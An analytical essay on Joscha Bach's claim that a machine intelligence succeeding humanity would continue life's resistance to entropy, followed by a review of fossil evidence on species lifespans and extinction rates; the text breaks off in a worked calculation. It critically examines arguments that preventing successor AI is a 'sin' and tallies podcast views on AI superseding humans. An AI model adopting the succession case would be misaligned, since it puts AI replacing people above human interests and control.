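# Species turnover and whether intelligence that succeeds humanity would continue life on Earth

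## What is the argument that machine intelligence would carry on life after humanity?

A successor intelligence is an artificial intelligence that takes over the leading role humans now have on Earth, whether or not humans survive. People who think about the long-term future of AI disagree about whether such a takeover would end the line of descent that runs from the first cells to the present or carry on what life has been doing all along. Those who expect continuation often start from species turnover, the continual loss of species and their replacement by new ones. They argue that humanity is a species, so it too will eventually give way to something else.

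Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, made this argument briefly in August 2023 on episode 392 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*). He and Fridman were discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone and who, as Fridman recalled, had advised young people to prepare for a short life. Bach did not find the advice useful. He said he also disagreed more deeply, because he does not think life on Earth is about humans. He cares about "complexity on earth, resisting entropy by building structure that develops agency and awareness", and he sees humans as a very small part of that.

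He later called humanity "a temporary species". Most species last for a while before others replace them, he said, much as one generation of people replaces another. This "generational and species change" would end only with AI, once "we" have become software. On this larger view, he argued, the point is life on Earth, or "defeating entropy for as long as we can", so preventing AI "looks like a very big sin".

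### Species, lineages and entropy

Bach's few sentences draw on two sciences, and it helps to have their vocabulary straight before taking the argument apart.

A species, by the most familiar definition, is a group of organisms that can breed with one another and have fertile young. Labradors and poodles belong to one species, since their puppies can grow up and have puppies. Palaeontologists can't observe whether fossil species interbred, so they mostly tell them apart by the shape of bones and shells. A lineage is a chain of ancestors and descendants linked by reproduction, such as a grandmother, her daughter and her daughter's son. Extinction is the death of a species' last member. Pseudoextinction is the disappearance of a species because it changed into another, so its lineage continues, much as a family continues after changing its surname from Schmidt to Smith.

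Bach's comparison between generations and species blurs this last distinction. Children descend from the parents they replace, but a species that takes the place of an extinct one need not descend from it. He does distinguish the two cases in another interview from 2023, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, where he says that humanity will either go extinct and make room for "more cuddly species" or mutate, over a very long time, into something people today would not recognise. The first outcome is extinction and the second is pseudoextinction. A machine that people build fits neither description well, because nobody gives birth to it but it does not arise independently of its predecessors.

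Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state. Milk in coffee can be scattered through the cup in vastly more ways than it can sit in one white blob, so the mixed coffee has higher entropy, and more stirring won't bring the blob back. In an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, entropy never falls, apart from tiny fluctuations. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. A charged torch battery has free energy, but if the torch stays on overnight, that energy turns into faint warmth in the room, which can't power the torch.

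Bach seems to use "resisting entropy" to mean something close to survival. In an interview on The Inside View, he describes agency as the ability to change the future and says that people mostly use it to survive, which he describes as keeping entropy at bay "by creating complexity". "Resisting entropy" needs care if taken literally, because an organism is not an isolated system. Bach also says there that the purpose of agency is to minimise free energy, which he explains as observing one's circumstances and making the most of them. "Free energy" in this sense has more to do with how minds fit themselves to the world than with stored energy.

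### The argument in six steps

Bach was talking, and he never laid his reasoning out in order. Set out as numbered steps, with a note on what kind of claim each one is, it goes roughly like this:

1. Species die out or turn into other species, and new ones take their place. Humanity is a species, so humanity is temporary. (Empirical. Bach says so outright.)
2. Changeable species, humans among them, last less long than stable ones. (Empirical. A reconstruction: Bach does not say it in the podcast.)
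3. Life's achievement is to resist entropy by building complexity. (Part empirical, part conceptual, with a value judgement inside it. Stated.)
4. Machine intelligence could keep this up for longer than organisms can. (Empirical, and a forecast. Stated in part.)
5. A machine intelligence that kept it up would therefore be a continuation of life. (Conceptual. Unstated.)
6. So it would be wrong to prevent such machines. (Moral. Stated, though the principle behind it is not.)

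People generally agree that species come and go, but they agree much less about what this means for humanity and on what timescale. In the podcast, Bach says he does not have very high hopes of humanity being around in a million years, and that extinction is probably not near.

The claim about life's achievement (step 3) combines a fact with a judgement. Physics and biology can settle whether organisms keep themselves in order while their surroundings run down, but not whether this is what life on Earth is *about*. Rivers carve valleys, yet hardly anyone thinks that is what rivers are about. Bach is open about the judgement: he calls the process "very beautiful" and adds that it is so to him. Endurance also can't be all he values, since a diamond can keep its structure for a billion years without carrying on anything that life does. Both of his formulations require more than endurance. The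 earlier one includes "agency and awareness", and the later one says that whoever is defeating entropy should be as interesting as possible. A successor that lasted a very long time without awareness would not meet his own description.

Bach argues that machines could do this for longer (step 4) because they would be more adaptable. Organisms adjust to new conditions chiefly by dying and leaving offspring that differ a little from themselves. On The Inside View he calls this process horrible and describes grandchildren as the means by which a family adapts to changing circumstances. Software could rewrite itself instead of dying, and he says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it would be "infinitely adaptable". He asserts this about software in the abstract, without mentioning in that passage the chips, power stations and repair crews that software depends on. On The Inside View he allows that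 being biological might be an advantage in some circumstances.

It is also unclear who would escape species turnover. Bach says that "we" have AI, become software and no longer undergo species change. He had just been talking with Fridman about uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a machine, which suggests that humanity would outlast biology in another form. But a few sentences later he talks about preventing AI, and Fridman takes him to mean an AI that "supersedes humans". A defender of the argument would have to show that an uploaded person is still the same person, or that this does not matter, if humans become software, and that the machines continue anything at all if they replace humans.

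Bach assumes that continuity (step 5) without arguing for it when he says that the matter is about life on Earth *or* about defeating entropy, as though these were the same. He is also inconsistent about it. In the earlier podcast passage, he says the thinking systems are "not built from organisms" and will coexist with life on Earth, which implies that they are not part of it. Yet he also speaks of "digital life", and on The Inside View he says that if new kinds of molecules could be made to think and feel, life would move on to its next stage. Whether anything that does what life does counts as life, or as its continuation, is a conceptual question, so observing a future machine would not answer it without some prior view of what life is.

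The moral conclusion (step 6) does not follow from the other five steps without a further principle that connects "this would continue life" with "nobody may prevent it". One such principle is that the continuation of life is good enough to outweigh what present people stand to lose. Bach knows the objection that facts about the world do not yield duties. On The Inside View he agrees that the existence of murder does not make murder good, but says that people have to derive what they ought to do from what is possible and from the consequences of their choices. That is true, but knowing what is possible only rules out some options and does not settle which of the remaining ones is best.

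Bach's conclusion is harder to reach because he also expects more complexity and more intelligent species after humans, whatever happens. If he is right, halting AI would not halt life, and halting it would have to be wrong for some other reason, perhaps because the future would be poorer or shorter than the one machines could have brought about. He gives a partial reply on The Inside View, where he says that humans, while they are here, will keep any other intelligent species from emerging, as dinosaurs held back mammals until the meteor came. He also suspects that the present generation may be the last with the means to build AI, because he doubts that technological civilisation can sustain itself for many more decades. Together, these remarks turn the argument into one about a limited time in which AI can be built, and it then depends heavily on a gloomy forecast for civilisation.

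### The claim about changeable species

In the two podcast passages, Bach says only that most species are around for a while, not that changeable or dynamic species are short-lived. He comes closest on The Inside View, where he contrasts species that stay stable for a long time with things that rise very fast, which tend "to come down pretty hard". He doesn't think humans look like the kind of species that is around for tens of millions of years, and says that "Per default, we are dead".

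Bach's evidence is the growth of the human population from a few hundred million in the agricultural age to several billion in a technological society that he considers fragile. He compares humanity to locusts, which are ordinarily harmless grasshoppers. Once enough of them start to breed and eat as fast as they can, the rest have to do the same or lose out. Bach likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by taking more, no matter what the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had held back. On this view, a country that chose to live within its means would be overtaken by others. Bach presents the account of locusts as his own understanding and invites listeners to correct it.

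Bach's locust comparison describes a boom and crash that the species survives, so it supports less than it seems to. He says that swarming is bad for the locusts for some years, but that they switch into it to avoid extinction. When his interviewer pressed him, he partly conceded the point, saying that he mainly expected the end of a peaceful technological civilisation with abundant food, "not necessarily" of the species. Asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, he declined to give a number, and he later said that he could be wrong in many ways.

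"Fast" can also mean more than one thing here. Bach is talking about a single species that multiplied on a deposit of fossil fuel. A palaeontologist who asks whether changeable groups die out sooner is asking whether groups that gain new species quickly also lose them quickly. The fossil record can answer that question, but the answer might tell us rather little about Bach's case.

The argument does not need step 2, the claim that humanity is more changeable than most species. If every species is temporary, so is humanity. Step 2 only makes the matter more urgent.

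### Bach's qualifications

Bach advocates human replacement less strongly than the six steps suggest. He tells Fridman that thinking machines will "probably not completely displace life on earth". He expects them to live alongside it and make life and consciousness on Earth far more interesting. He says that humans could well become part of something larger, "if we're lucky".

Bach's remarks on uploading suggest what he has in mind. The mind would spread from the brain into a larger substrate (the physical stuff on which a mind runs) and merge with what it found there, rather than being copied into a computer synapse by synapse. Fridman offered him an imaginary red button that would do this to him and dissolve his present sense of identity. Bach said he would press it if not for his responsibilities to his wife, children and friends, who wanted him around, and that those responsibilities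 were "negotiable to some degree". Plenty of people would not press it, and they may not consider themselves lucky to be "integrated into something larger".

Bach also suggests that AI could rescue humanity. After a discussion of climate change and of consequences that arrive generations late, he says he suspects that "if humanity continues, it'll be due to AI". On The Inside View he explains how that might work. He says events now move faster than anyone can predict, so leaders have stopped planning far ahead. If everyone could consult a truthful AI about the consequences of a purchase, a business decision or a personal choice, humanity might begin to act coherently as a species. Someone who cared only about human survival could accept this argument in full and still reject every claim about entropy and the continuation of life. It is also in slight tension with the claim that humanity is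 bound to be temporary, because a rescue would postpone the turnover that the argument for machine succession starts from.

Bach also takes the dangers seriously. He tells Fridman that machines might gain control of processes on which life on Earth depends and cause large-scale disasters. On The Inside View he calls current AI systems golems, automata that follow whatever script their makers give them, and says that stupid AI will come first by default. He fears that AIs and humans might fight so hard over resources that the planet gets "formatted" before anything interesting can grow back. He considers the destruction of all life extremely unlikely, and the deliberate extermination of humanity by AI possible but not very likely. As a remedy, he wants research on conscious AI, meaning systems that can work out what they are and what they should align themselves with.

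These worries narrow the argument a good deal. If only a conscious and reflective machine would carry on what matters, then steps 4 and 5 hold only for that kind of machine. At most, it would be wrong to prevent such machines, and it might be right to delay other kinds. Bach's interviewer on The Inside View made a similar point, that someone who hopes for a long and rich posthuman future has reason to go slowly, because haste could lose nearly all of it. Bach doubts that delay makes anything better, and he fears that trying to slow AI down would lock in a worse world. The two agree about much of what a good future would contain, but disagree about whether waiting makes it more likely.

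Two more of Bach's remarks affect how seriously to take the word "sin". He thinks AI will probably happen anyway, because humanity is no better at coordinating to stop it than at coordinating to stop carbon emissions. If so, he is calling something a sin that nobody is able to do. And when Fridman asked how many of the possible AI futures would please him, whether or not they killed humans, Bach said that there was "no single answer". It depended on his perspective, and he lived most of his life from a human one, including as a parent. Resistance to AI looks to him like fungi objecting to photosynthesis only when he takes a wider view. On that reading, his verdict on preventing AI reflects one perspective, and he does not say why it should override the others.

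### How common the argument is

Bach is not alone in talking about succession. The podcaster Daniel Faggella ran a six-part series on what he calls worthy successors, posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future, and he closed it with The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, an interview subtitled "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. The "longest game" is Bach's phrase for the standard by which he judges an agent.)

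For a rough count there is a study of Fridman's own show. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from episodes 1 to 493, which Fridman released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models read each speaker's statements independently and a third combined their results. Of the 1,943 conclusions this produced, 209 concerned existential risk, meaning roughly whether AI might wipe humanity out: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then sorted the reasoning by causal mechanism, and arrived at 38 mechanisms on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic. The ones closest to succession are these:

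| Argument | Side | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 6 |
| Advanced AI protects humanity from other existential threats | Optimistic | 5 |
| AI carries Earth's life and human legacy into space | Optimistic | 4 |
| AI helps to send copies of life to other planets, which lowers the risk of losing it all | Optimistic | 2 |
| Machines outlast biological humans over cosmic time | Pessimistic | 2 |
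| The loss of all conscious minds would destroy all value | Pessimistic | 2 |
| AI extends life's drive against entropy | Optimistic | 1 |
| Extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pathogen | Optimistic | 1 |

The entropy argument is rare. Koçak and colleagues do not name the one speaker who gives it, but the steps they record closely follow Bach's passage: life resists entropy and builds complexity, AI extends that drive, AI and biological life can coexist, and AI may integrate humanity into something larger. The broader idea that machines might take Earth's life or its legacy further than humans can is more common, and the fear that machines will take over is more common still.

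The counts are small and come from one host's guests, so they are weak evidence of wider opinion. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Their check did not cover the later sorting into mechanisms, and a different sorting would change the numbers in the table.

The table shows fairly clearly that the same forecast appears on both sides. The four speakers who hope that AI will carry life into space and the two who expect machines to outlast humanity share most of their premises: human bodies are fragile, while machines can hibernate and repair themselves. The hopeful speakers conclude that something of Earth survives even if biological humans die, while the other two conclude that biological intelligence was a brief phase and the future belongs to machines. Across the existential-risk debate as a whole, Koçak and colleagues found that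 values were seldom the root of a disagreement. In an average pair of opposing arguments, values accounted for 11.1 per cent of root disagreements (those that did not derive from another disagreement), compared with 40.1 per cent for claims about cause and effect and 25.7 per cent for forecasts. For the group of arguments about whether AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, though, they describe the dispute as being over both forecasts and evaluations.

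## How long do species last, and do the changeable ones die out sooner?

Bach claims that species last only for a while, and palaeontologists can estimate how long. They can also test whether changeable species die out sooner than stable ones, though the answer depends heavily on what "changeable" means.

### Measuring the lifespan of a species

To estimate how long a species lasted, palaeontologists subtract the age of its youngest known fossil from the age of its oldest. The result is nearly always too short, because very few animals become fossils and the oldest one found is unlikely to be among the first of its species. Suppose an antelope species lived from 10 million to 7 million years ago, but its oldest and youngest known fossils are 9.2 million and 7.8 million years old. Its measured duration would be 1.4 million years, less than half of the true 3 million.

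Human relatives show how large the gap between a lineage's origin and its oldest known fossils can be. *Parting ways* (2026), a paper on the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, reports virtually no fossils from the human side older than 7.3 million years. But Bobe and Wood, who allowed for missing fossils, estimated that *Sahelanthropus*, one of the earliest candidates for a human relative, originated 9 million years ago.

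Researchers have ways to correct for such gaps. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations in North American fossil canids*, a study of extinct members of the dog family, used PyRate, a program that models how species arise, die out and leave fossils. For each species, PyRate produces a spread of plausible dates of origin and another of extinction. The study used the time between the middle values of the two spreads as the species' duration.

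Species found in only one layer of rock complicate estimates of how long species last. In *Do species factories exist?*, a study of fossil mammals, one large set of species had an average duration of 2.5 million years, which rose to 4.1 million once the researchers left out species found in only one time unit. Some of those species were short-lived, while others only seem so because they left few fossils, and it is hard to tell which.

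The way palaeontologists name species causes a different kind of error. As *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* explains, they generally recognise a new fossil species when a new trait appears that fossils can preserve, such as an extra ridge on a tooth. If a whole population slowly acquires that ridge, its species name changes even though the lineage hasn't died out. Such pseudoextinctions make species look shorter-lived than the lineages they belong to. Frozen Evolution's *Extinction predispositions* mentions that groups may differ in duration because their bodies change at different speeds, or because their taxonomists have different habits. Naming can also make a species look too long-lived, because two species that differ only in song or colour leave the same bones and are counted as one.

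For large groups, researchers can also estimate how long species last from the rate at which the group loses them. *Five palaeobiological laws needed to understand the evolution of the living biota* (Marshall, 2017) gives the formulas. If a group loses species at a constant rate μ, the mean duration is 1/μ, and the median, the age by which half of the species have gone extinct, is 0.693/μ. North American mammals have left at least 3,000 fossil species. After a correction for missing fossils, their rate is 0.43 extinctions per species per million years, which gives a mean of 2.3 million years and a median of 1.6 million. The median is lower because a few long-lived species raise the mean.

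Mammals are at the short end of the range. The table lists Marshall's figures alongside those compiled by the palaeontologist David Raup and reprinted in *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens*. It also includes a figure for molluscs from Frozen Evolution and one for radiolarians, single-celled plankton with glassy skeletons, from *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record of marine plankton*.

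| Group | Average species duration (million years) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graptoloids (extinct floating colonies) | 0.65–1 | Marshall |
| Mammals since the dinosaurs | 1–2 | *Q&A* |
| Crinoids (sea lilies), late Palaeozoic | 1.4–2.7 | Marshall |
| North American mammals | 2.3 | Marshall |
| Flowering plants | about 3 | Marshall |
| Conifers | just over 5 | Marshall |
| Planktonic foraminifera (shelled single cells) | 5–10 | Marshall |
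| Marine invertebrates | 5–10 | *Q&A* |
| Radiolarians, Southern Ocean | 6.6–9.6 | *Abundance does not predict extinction risk* |
| Marine mussels and snails | 10–20 | Frozen Evolution |
| Ferns and their allies | about 12 | Marshall |
| Cycads (palm-like seed plants) | about 15 | Marshall |

These averages are rough. Raup's compilation gives an average of 2 million years for Silurian graptolites, at least twice Marshall's figure for graptoloids. For all animals, the *Q&A* puts the average at about 1 to 10 million years, with the upper end more common.

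Bach is right on the basic point that species come and go. Because species are short-lived, a great many have gone extinct. Marshall calculates that if mammal species everywhere lasted about as long as those in North America, some 157,000 have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and about 27 are extinct for every one alive today.

### Constant extinction and the Red Queen

According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, set out to show that a species' probability of extinction rises with its age and found that it does not. On that finding, a species that has already lasted two million years is no more likely to die out soon than a younger one, even though the average is 2.3 million years.

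Van Valen worked with survivorship curves, which demographers use for people. For a given group he plotted, on a logarithmic scale, the share of its members that had lasted at least one million years, at least two million, and so on. On this scale, a straight line means the group loses the same fraction of its survivors in every period. For people the line bends downwards, because a ninety-year-old is much more likely than a thirty-year-old to die within the year. Van Valen's lines were close to straight for many fossil groups, from ammonites to mammals. He published this in 1973 as "A New Evolutionary Law". Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, recounts that several leading journals, including *Nature*, had rejected the paper, so Van Valen founded his own journal and published the paper as its first article.

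Extinction hazard is the chance that a species dies out in a given period, provided it has survived to the start of that period. Van Valen found that within a group this hazard hardly depends on a species' age, much as a uranium atom's chance of decaying doesn't rise as it gets older. At Marshall's rate, a North American mammal species has about a 35 per cent chance of dying out within the next million years, whether it is new or already five million years old. About one species in nine lasts more than five million years, and about one in seventy lasts more than ten million.

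The claim was narrower than the word "law" suggests. When Van Valen restated it some years later in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, he limited it to groups whose members live in ecologically similar ways, and said the risk of extinction differs between groups. It also applies only to background extinction, the ordinary loss of species outside mass extinctions.

Van Valen's explanation is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. A species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which also evolve. If hares get faster, slow foxes starve and the next generations of foxes are faster too, so the hares are no safer than before. On average, one species' gain is another's loss. A species therefore doesn't become safer the longer it survives, and it keeps evolving until some rival or enemy changes in a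 way it can't match. *Running with the Red Queen* contrasts this explanation with an older picture in which a species evolves towards the best design for its surroundings and then more or less stops.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that changeable species die out sooner. If Van Valen was right about the mechanism, a species survives by changing, and one that stopped changing would fall behind.

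The main alternative is the Court Jester model, which attributes extinction to unpredictable changes in the physical world, such as shifts in climate, rather than to other species. Solé suggests that the Red Queen may matter more over short periods, and climate and the movement of continents more over long ones. A straight survivorship curve cannot decide between the two models, because droughts and volcanoes that struck old and young species alike would produce the same line as an endless race between foxes and hares. Other evidence is needed, and Solé reports that one study of land mammals strongly favoured the Red Queen, while work on some other groups found a mixture of causes.

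### Tests of the law

Many tests of constant extinction have used genera, the groups one level above species, because they are easier to identify from incomplete fossils. But Raup argued early on that if the extinction risk is constant for species, the curve for genera should not be straight. A genus typically starts with one species and ends only when its last one dies out. Older genera tend to contain several species, which makes them less likely to disappear. Old genera can therefore be safer than young ones even if no species gets safer with age.

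Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested whether a mammal species' risk of extinction stays constant or rises as the species ages, apparently the first systematic test in mammals at the species level. Of the nineteen mammal orders with enough fossils, sixteen fitted a constant risk best, including the six largest: rodents, even-toed hoofed mammals, carnivores, odd-toed hoofed mammals, primates, and the order that contains shrews and hedgehogs. The other three, all sparsely sampled, seemed to fit a rising risk better. Risk also seemed to rise with age in hominins, the human branch of the primates, but Žliobaitė warns that the data are few and that researchers may have split hominin fossils into too many species.

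Species tend to spread, reach a peak and then shrink before they vanish. This looks like ageing, which seems to conflict with a constant hazard of extinction. Žliobaitė's models reproduce both patterns if a species spreads on its own but competitors stop its spread. A species' age is a poor guide to how much time it has left because nobody can tell from it when a strong competitor will appear.

The law holds less well in a crisis. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* measured the effect of age with a number that equals 1 if age makes no difference and is higher if older species are at greater risk. Over the Late Cretaceous as a whole, the number was 1.08, with a margin of error that includes 1. During the dinosaurs' last ten million years, when they were in decline, it rose to 1.48, with a margin that excludes 1. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions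 during the Permo–Triassic* found the same contrast in insects. Age had no detectable effect in calm periods, but older lineages were much more likely to die out in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. The researchers speculate that old lineages had adapted to conditions that were disappearing.

Among marine genera, by contrast, the older ones survive better. One explanation is that genera toughen as they age, perhaps because they spread or become more deeply embedded in their ecosystems. In a preprint, *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern could arise without any genus toughening. Their model gives each genus a fixed toughness at birth and adds random good or bad luck at each extinction event. The genera with the lowest combined scores die, and the number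 of deaths is set to match the fossil record. The average toughness of the surviving genera rises with age because the fragile ones tend to die first, even though no individual genus becomes tougher.

The model has one adjustable number, which sets how much luck matters. It accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in survival across 84 events and reproduced almost exactly how extinction risk falls with age. When Tikhonov and colleagues let toughness grow over time, the fit barely improved and the best-fitting growth rate was close to zero. In the model, a little over half of all extinctions happened to genera that were tough enough to survive but had bad luck. Some genera may still toughen with age, since the model covers only totals, but the results mean that long survival is not evidence that survival itself makes a lineage safer.

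A newer dispute concerns neutral theory, which treats the species in a community as ecologically interchangeable and attributes their spread and decline to chance births and deaths. New species start out rare, so the theory predicts that they are the most likely to go extinct. Saulsbury and colleagues found that it accurately predicts the extinction rates of graptoloids and argued that the Red Queen hypothesis does not. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, replied that higher risk for young species may not be a general pattern. Even if it is, the Red Queen hypothesis can accommodate it, because young species occupy small areas and some that seem to go extinct have actually evolved into other species. Neutral theory also predicts that common species should outlast rare ones, but the radiolarian study found that abundance did not predict how long a species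 lasted.

The evidence for other groups is just as mixed. Nautilus reports that University of Zurich researchers, who modelled 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years, rejected a constant extinction risk for sharks and rays. *Origins of Biodiversity* notes that the risk rises with a species' age in some groups and falls in others. For mammal species, a constant risk looks like a good approximation except during upheavals. None of these tests suggests that species have a fixed lifespan.

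### Four ways to be changeable

Some groups of species have a higher extinction hazard than others. Bach's argument, as reconstructed earlier, is that dynamic species are the ones at high risk. "Dynamic" could mean that a species changes quickly in form, branches often into new species, breeds fast or behaves flexibly. Only frequent branching has a well-supported connection with short species lives, and that connection holds for groups. The argument depends on a single species dying out sooner because it is more changeable than its relatives, and nobody has shown that this happens.

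Fast change in form goes with short species durations almost by definition. Suppose two lineages both survive for 12 million years without branching. One changes its teeth enough every two million years to be given a new name, and the other looks the same throughout. A fossil catalogue would list six short-lived species for the first and one long-lived species for the second, although neither lineage has died out. To study real extinction, researchers have to separate it from renaming. *Extinction of fish-shaped marine reptiles associated with reduced evolutionary rates and global environmental volatility* (Fischer et al., 2016) looks at the pace of evolution itself, and its findings go against the claim that changeable species die out sooner. It links the end of the ichthyosaurs, dolphin-like reptiles of the dinosaur age, to slow evolution in an unstable environment. This is only one group,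 but the result is what the Red Queen hypothesis would predict.

The classic evidence on branching comes from the palaeontologist Steven Stanley, who found that groups that gain species quickly also lose them quickly. *Approaches to Macroevolution* reports that a wide range of data supports this pattern, though only loosely, across many clades (a clade is an ancestral species and all its descendants). It describes some clades that branch rapidly into short-lived species and others that produce few new species but long-lasting ones.

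Some of this correlation is unavoidable. A clade that lost species quickly and gained them slowly would soon die out, and Marshall points out that one that gained them quickly and lost hardly any would grow exponentially until it ran out of food and space. He treats it as a law that the two rates are nearly equal over a clade's history. For example, he calculates that even if today's roughly 5,500 mammal species are the product of 66 million years of unchecked growth, the branching rate need only have been 0.56 per species per million years, compared with an extinction rate of 0.43.

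A group that gains and loses species quickly is volatile, and volatility raises its risk of dying out even when gains exceed losses. By another of Marshall's formulas, the probability that a clade starting with one species will eventually die out is its extinction rate divided by its branching rate, provided the branching rate is higher. With the mammal rates, this is 0.43 divided by 0.56, or about 77 per cent. A slower clade with a branching rate of 0.23 and an extinction rate of 0.10 has the same net growth rate, 0.13, but its chance of dying out is only about 43 per cent. The faster clade goes through more branchings and extinctions in the same time, so a chance run of extinctions is more likely to leave it with no species, from which it cannot recover.

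Gilinsky (1994), in *Volatility and the Phanerozoic decline of background extinction intensity*, used this idea to explain why the background extinction rate has fallen over roughly the past half-billion years. Orders whose families appeared and went extinct quickly tended to die out early, and new orders with similarly high turnover rarely replaced them, leaving slow-turnover groups. Gilinsky then simulated branching trees, specifying only the chances of origination and extinction. The simulated groups behaved much like the real ones, which suggests that volatility alone could have removed the high-turnover orders, without any special weakness in them.

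*The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation* (Kröger, Franeck and Rasmussen, 2019) describes a shift that fits this account. Marine genera were short-lived in the Cambrian period, when rates of origination and extinction swung widely. One measure of their life expectancy then rose from 5 million years in the late Cambrian to more than 10 million in the next two periods.

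Gilinsky compared orders, and the correlation that Stanley described is between the average rates of whole clades, so this evidence doesn't show whether an individual species that changes more will die out sooner. It does imply that a species picked at random from a fast-branching clade will probably have a short life, but not that the species that change or branch most within a clade die first. Similarly, a town where many restaurants open each year is usually one where many close, but that is no reason to think that changing its menu makes a restaurant close sooner.

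*Do species factories exist?* provides evidence from fossil mammals that is a little closer to the level of species, and it suggests the opposite. The study looked for places and times in which unusually many new species appeared. Species that first appeared in these hotspots lasted 3.5 million years on average, compared with 2.5 million for the rest, and occupied larger areas. This evidence is still indirect, because a species that arose in a hotspot may not have given rise to many others itself.

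Fast breeding, if it has any effect, seems to protect species from extinction. Large mammals breed more slowly than small ones, so body size is a rough proxy for breeding speed. In *Higher origination and extinction rates in larger mammals*, Liow, Fortelius and colleagues (2008) studied Old World mammals of the Neogene, which began about 23 million years ago. After controlling for uneven sampling, they found that large mammals had higher rates of both origination and extinction than small ones, and therefore shorter durations. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* cites several studies of more recent animals in which low reproductive output was associated with a higher risk of extinction.

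Žliobaitė found that in the global record of mammals since the dinosaurs, a species' life expectancy was effectively independent of its body size, which disagrees with the results of Liow and colleagues. The two analyses cover different regions and periods, which may explain the difference. Fast breeders don't die out sooner in either analysis.

### Generalists and inventive birds

Flexible behaviour is the kind of changeability closest to what makes humans look dynamic, and the hardest to study in fossils. Teeth give some indication because they show roughly what an animal ate. In the study of fossil canids mentioned above, species with broader diets lasted longer than those with specialised ones. This is plausible because an animal that can eat several things has a fallback when one of them runs out. The researchers corrected for missing fossils, which matters because widespread and common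 animals leave more remains and would otherwise look longer-lived than they were.

It is less clear whether a wide range protects a species. Žliobaitė notes that other studies have found species with larger ranges less likely to go extinct. Yet in the mammal record as a whole, the largest area a species ever occupied was only very mildly correlated with how long it lasted. A species' range at its peak may differ from its range when it comes under threat, which would weaken the correlation even if a wide range does offer protection.

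The best evidence on behaviour itself comes from living birds. Ornithologists have long published notes on birds doing something new, such as getting at food in a new way, and researchers can count these notes to compare groups. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild and brain size in passerines* says that large-scale analyses of this kind have found that more innovative birds have a lower risk of extinction and more success in colonising new places. The study tested 203 birds of 15 species. Species that were better at extracting hidden food had higher rates of technical innovation in the wild and larger brains. Two other standard tests of flexibility, reversing a learned association and holding back for a reward, were unrelated to innovation. Behavioural flexibility may therefore be several traits, and this evidence on extinction covers only innovation.

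*Behavioral flexibility*, a review, adds that bird groups with more recorded innovations tend to contain more species. If inventive groups branch more, as the review suggests, then a group can be "dynamic" in two ways that have opposite links to survival. Innovation seems to lower a species' extinction risk, while frequent branching goes with shorter average species lifespans.

The bird evidence is seriously limited because a living bird species' extinction risk depends on the dangers it faces now, largely from people, rather than on whether it would last one million years or five. A bird that learns to feed from rubbish bins may do well in a city, but that skill may not help it when an ice age begins. The evidence therefore goes against the claim that flexible species are short-lived, at least over short periods, but it does not establish that flexibility helps a species survive longer over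 millions of years.

### Living fossils

The contrast between changeable species and stable ones is appealing largely because of living fossils, organisms that look much like their ancestors from hundreds of millions of years ago. The graptolites and their relatives are a good example. *Rhabdopleurid epibionts from the Ordovician Fezouata Shale biota* reports that the floating graptolites flourished for tens of millions of years, became less diverse by the late Ordovician and were extinct by the middle of the Carboniferous. Their relatives on the sea floor never became as diverse, but one of them, *Rhabdopleura*, is still alive half a billion years after the group first appeared, and it builds tubes much like those in the ancient rocks.

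The long survival of *Rhabdopleura* does not show that unchanging species last longer, because *Rhabdopleura* is a genus, and it is the genus's way of building a tube that has persisted. If each of its species lasted 15 million years, as long as those of cycads at the top of the range in the table, more than thirty would have had to follow one after another to cover 500 million years. Their soft bodies, defences against disease and chemistry could have changed many times without leaving a trace in the tubes. Cycads are often called living fossils too, but plants of this general form are far older than 15 million years, so the form has also outlasted individual species.

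Hindsight adds to the impression, because people notice *Rhabdopleura* for having survived, and nobody keeps a list of the slow-changing lineages that disappeared. As with the tough genera in the model by Tikhonov and colleagues, looking only at survivors makes whatever they have in common seem like the reason they survived. The graptolites do fit the pattern of volatile groups dying out before stable ones, but this is again a comparison between groups. Species kept dying out in both the floating and the sea-floor graptolites, but in the sea-floor group new species kept replacing them.

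## Does the turnover of species tell us how long humanity will last?

If humans face a constant extinction hazard, as most groups of mammals seem to, it is easy to calculate humanity's chances of survival from an average species duration. It is much harder to decide which average to use, and whether one based on other mammals applies to a species that tracks asteroids and builds nuclear weapons.

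### A worked example

If species like ours last one million years on average, their hazard, μ, is one in a million per year. Whatever humanity's age, its probability of surviving another *t* years is then e^(−μt), where e is roughly 2.718. For a century, μt is 0.0001, so the chance of extinction is about 1 in 10,000. For a million years, μt is 1, so the chance of survival is 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

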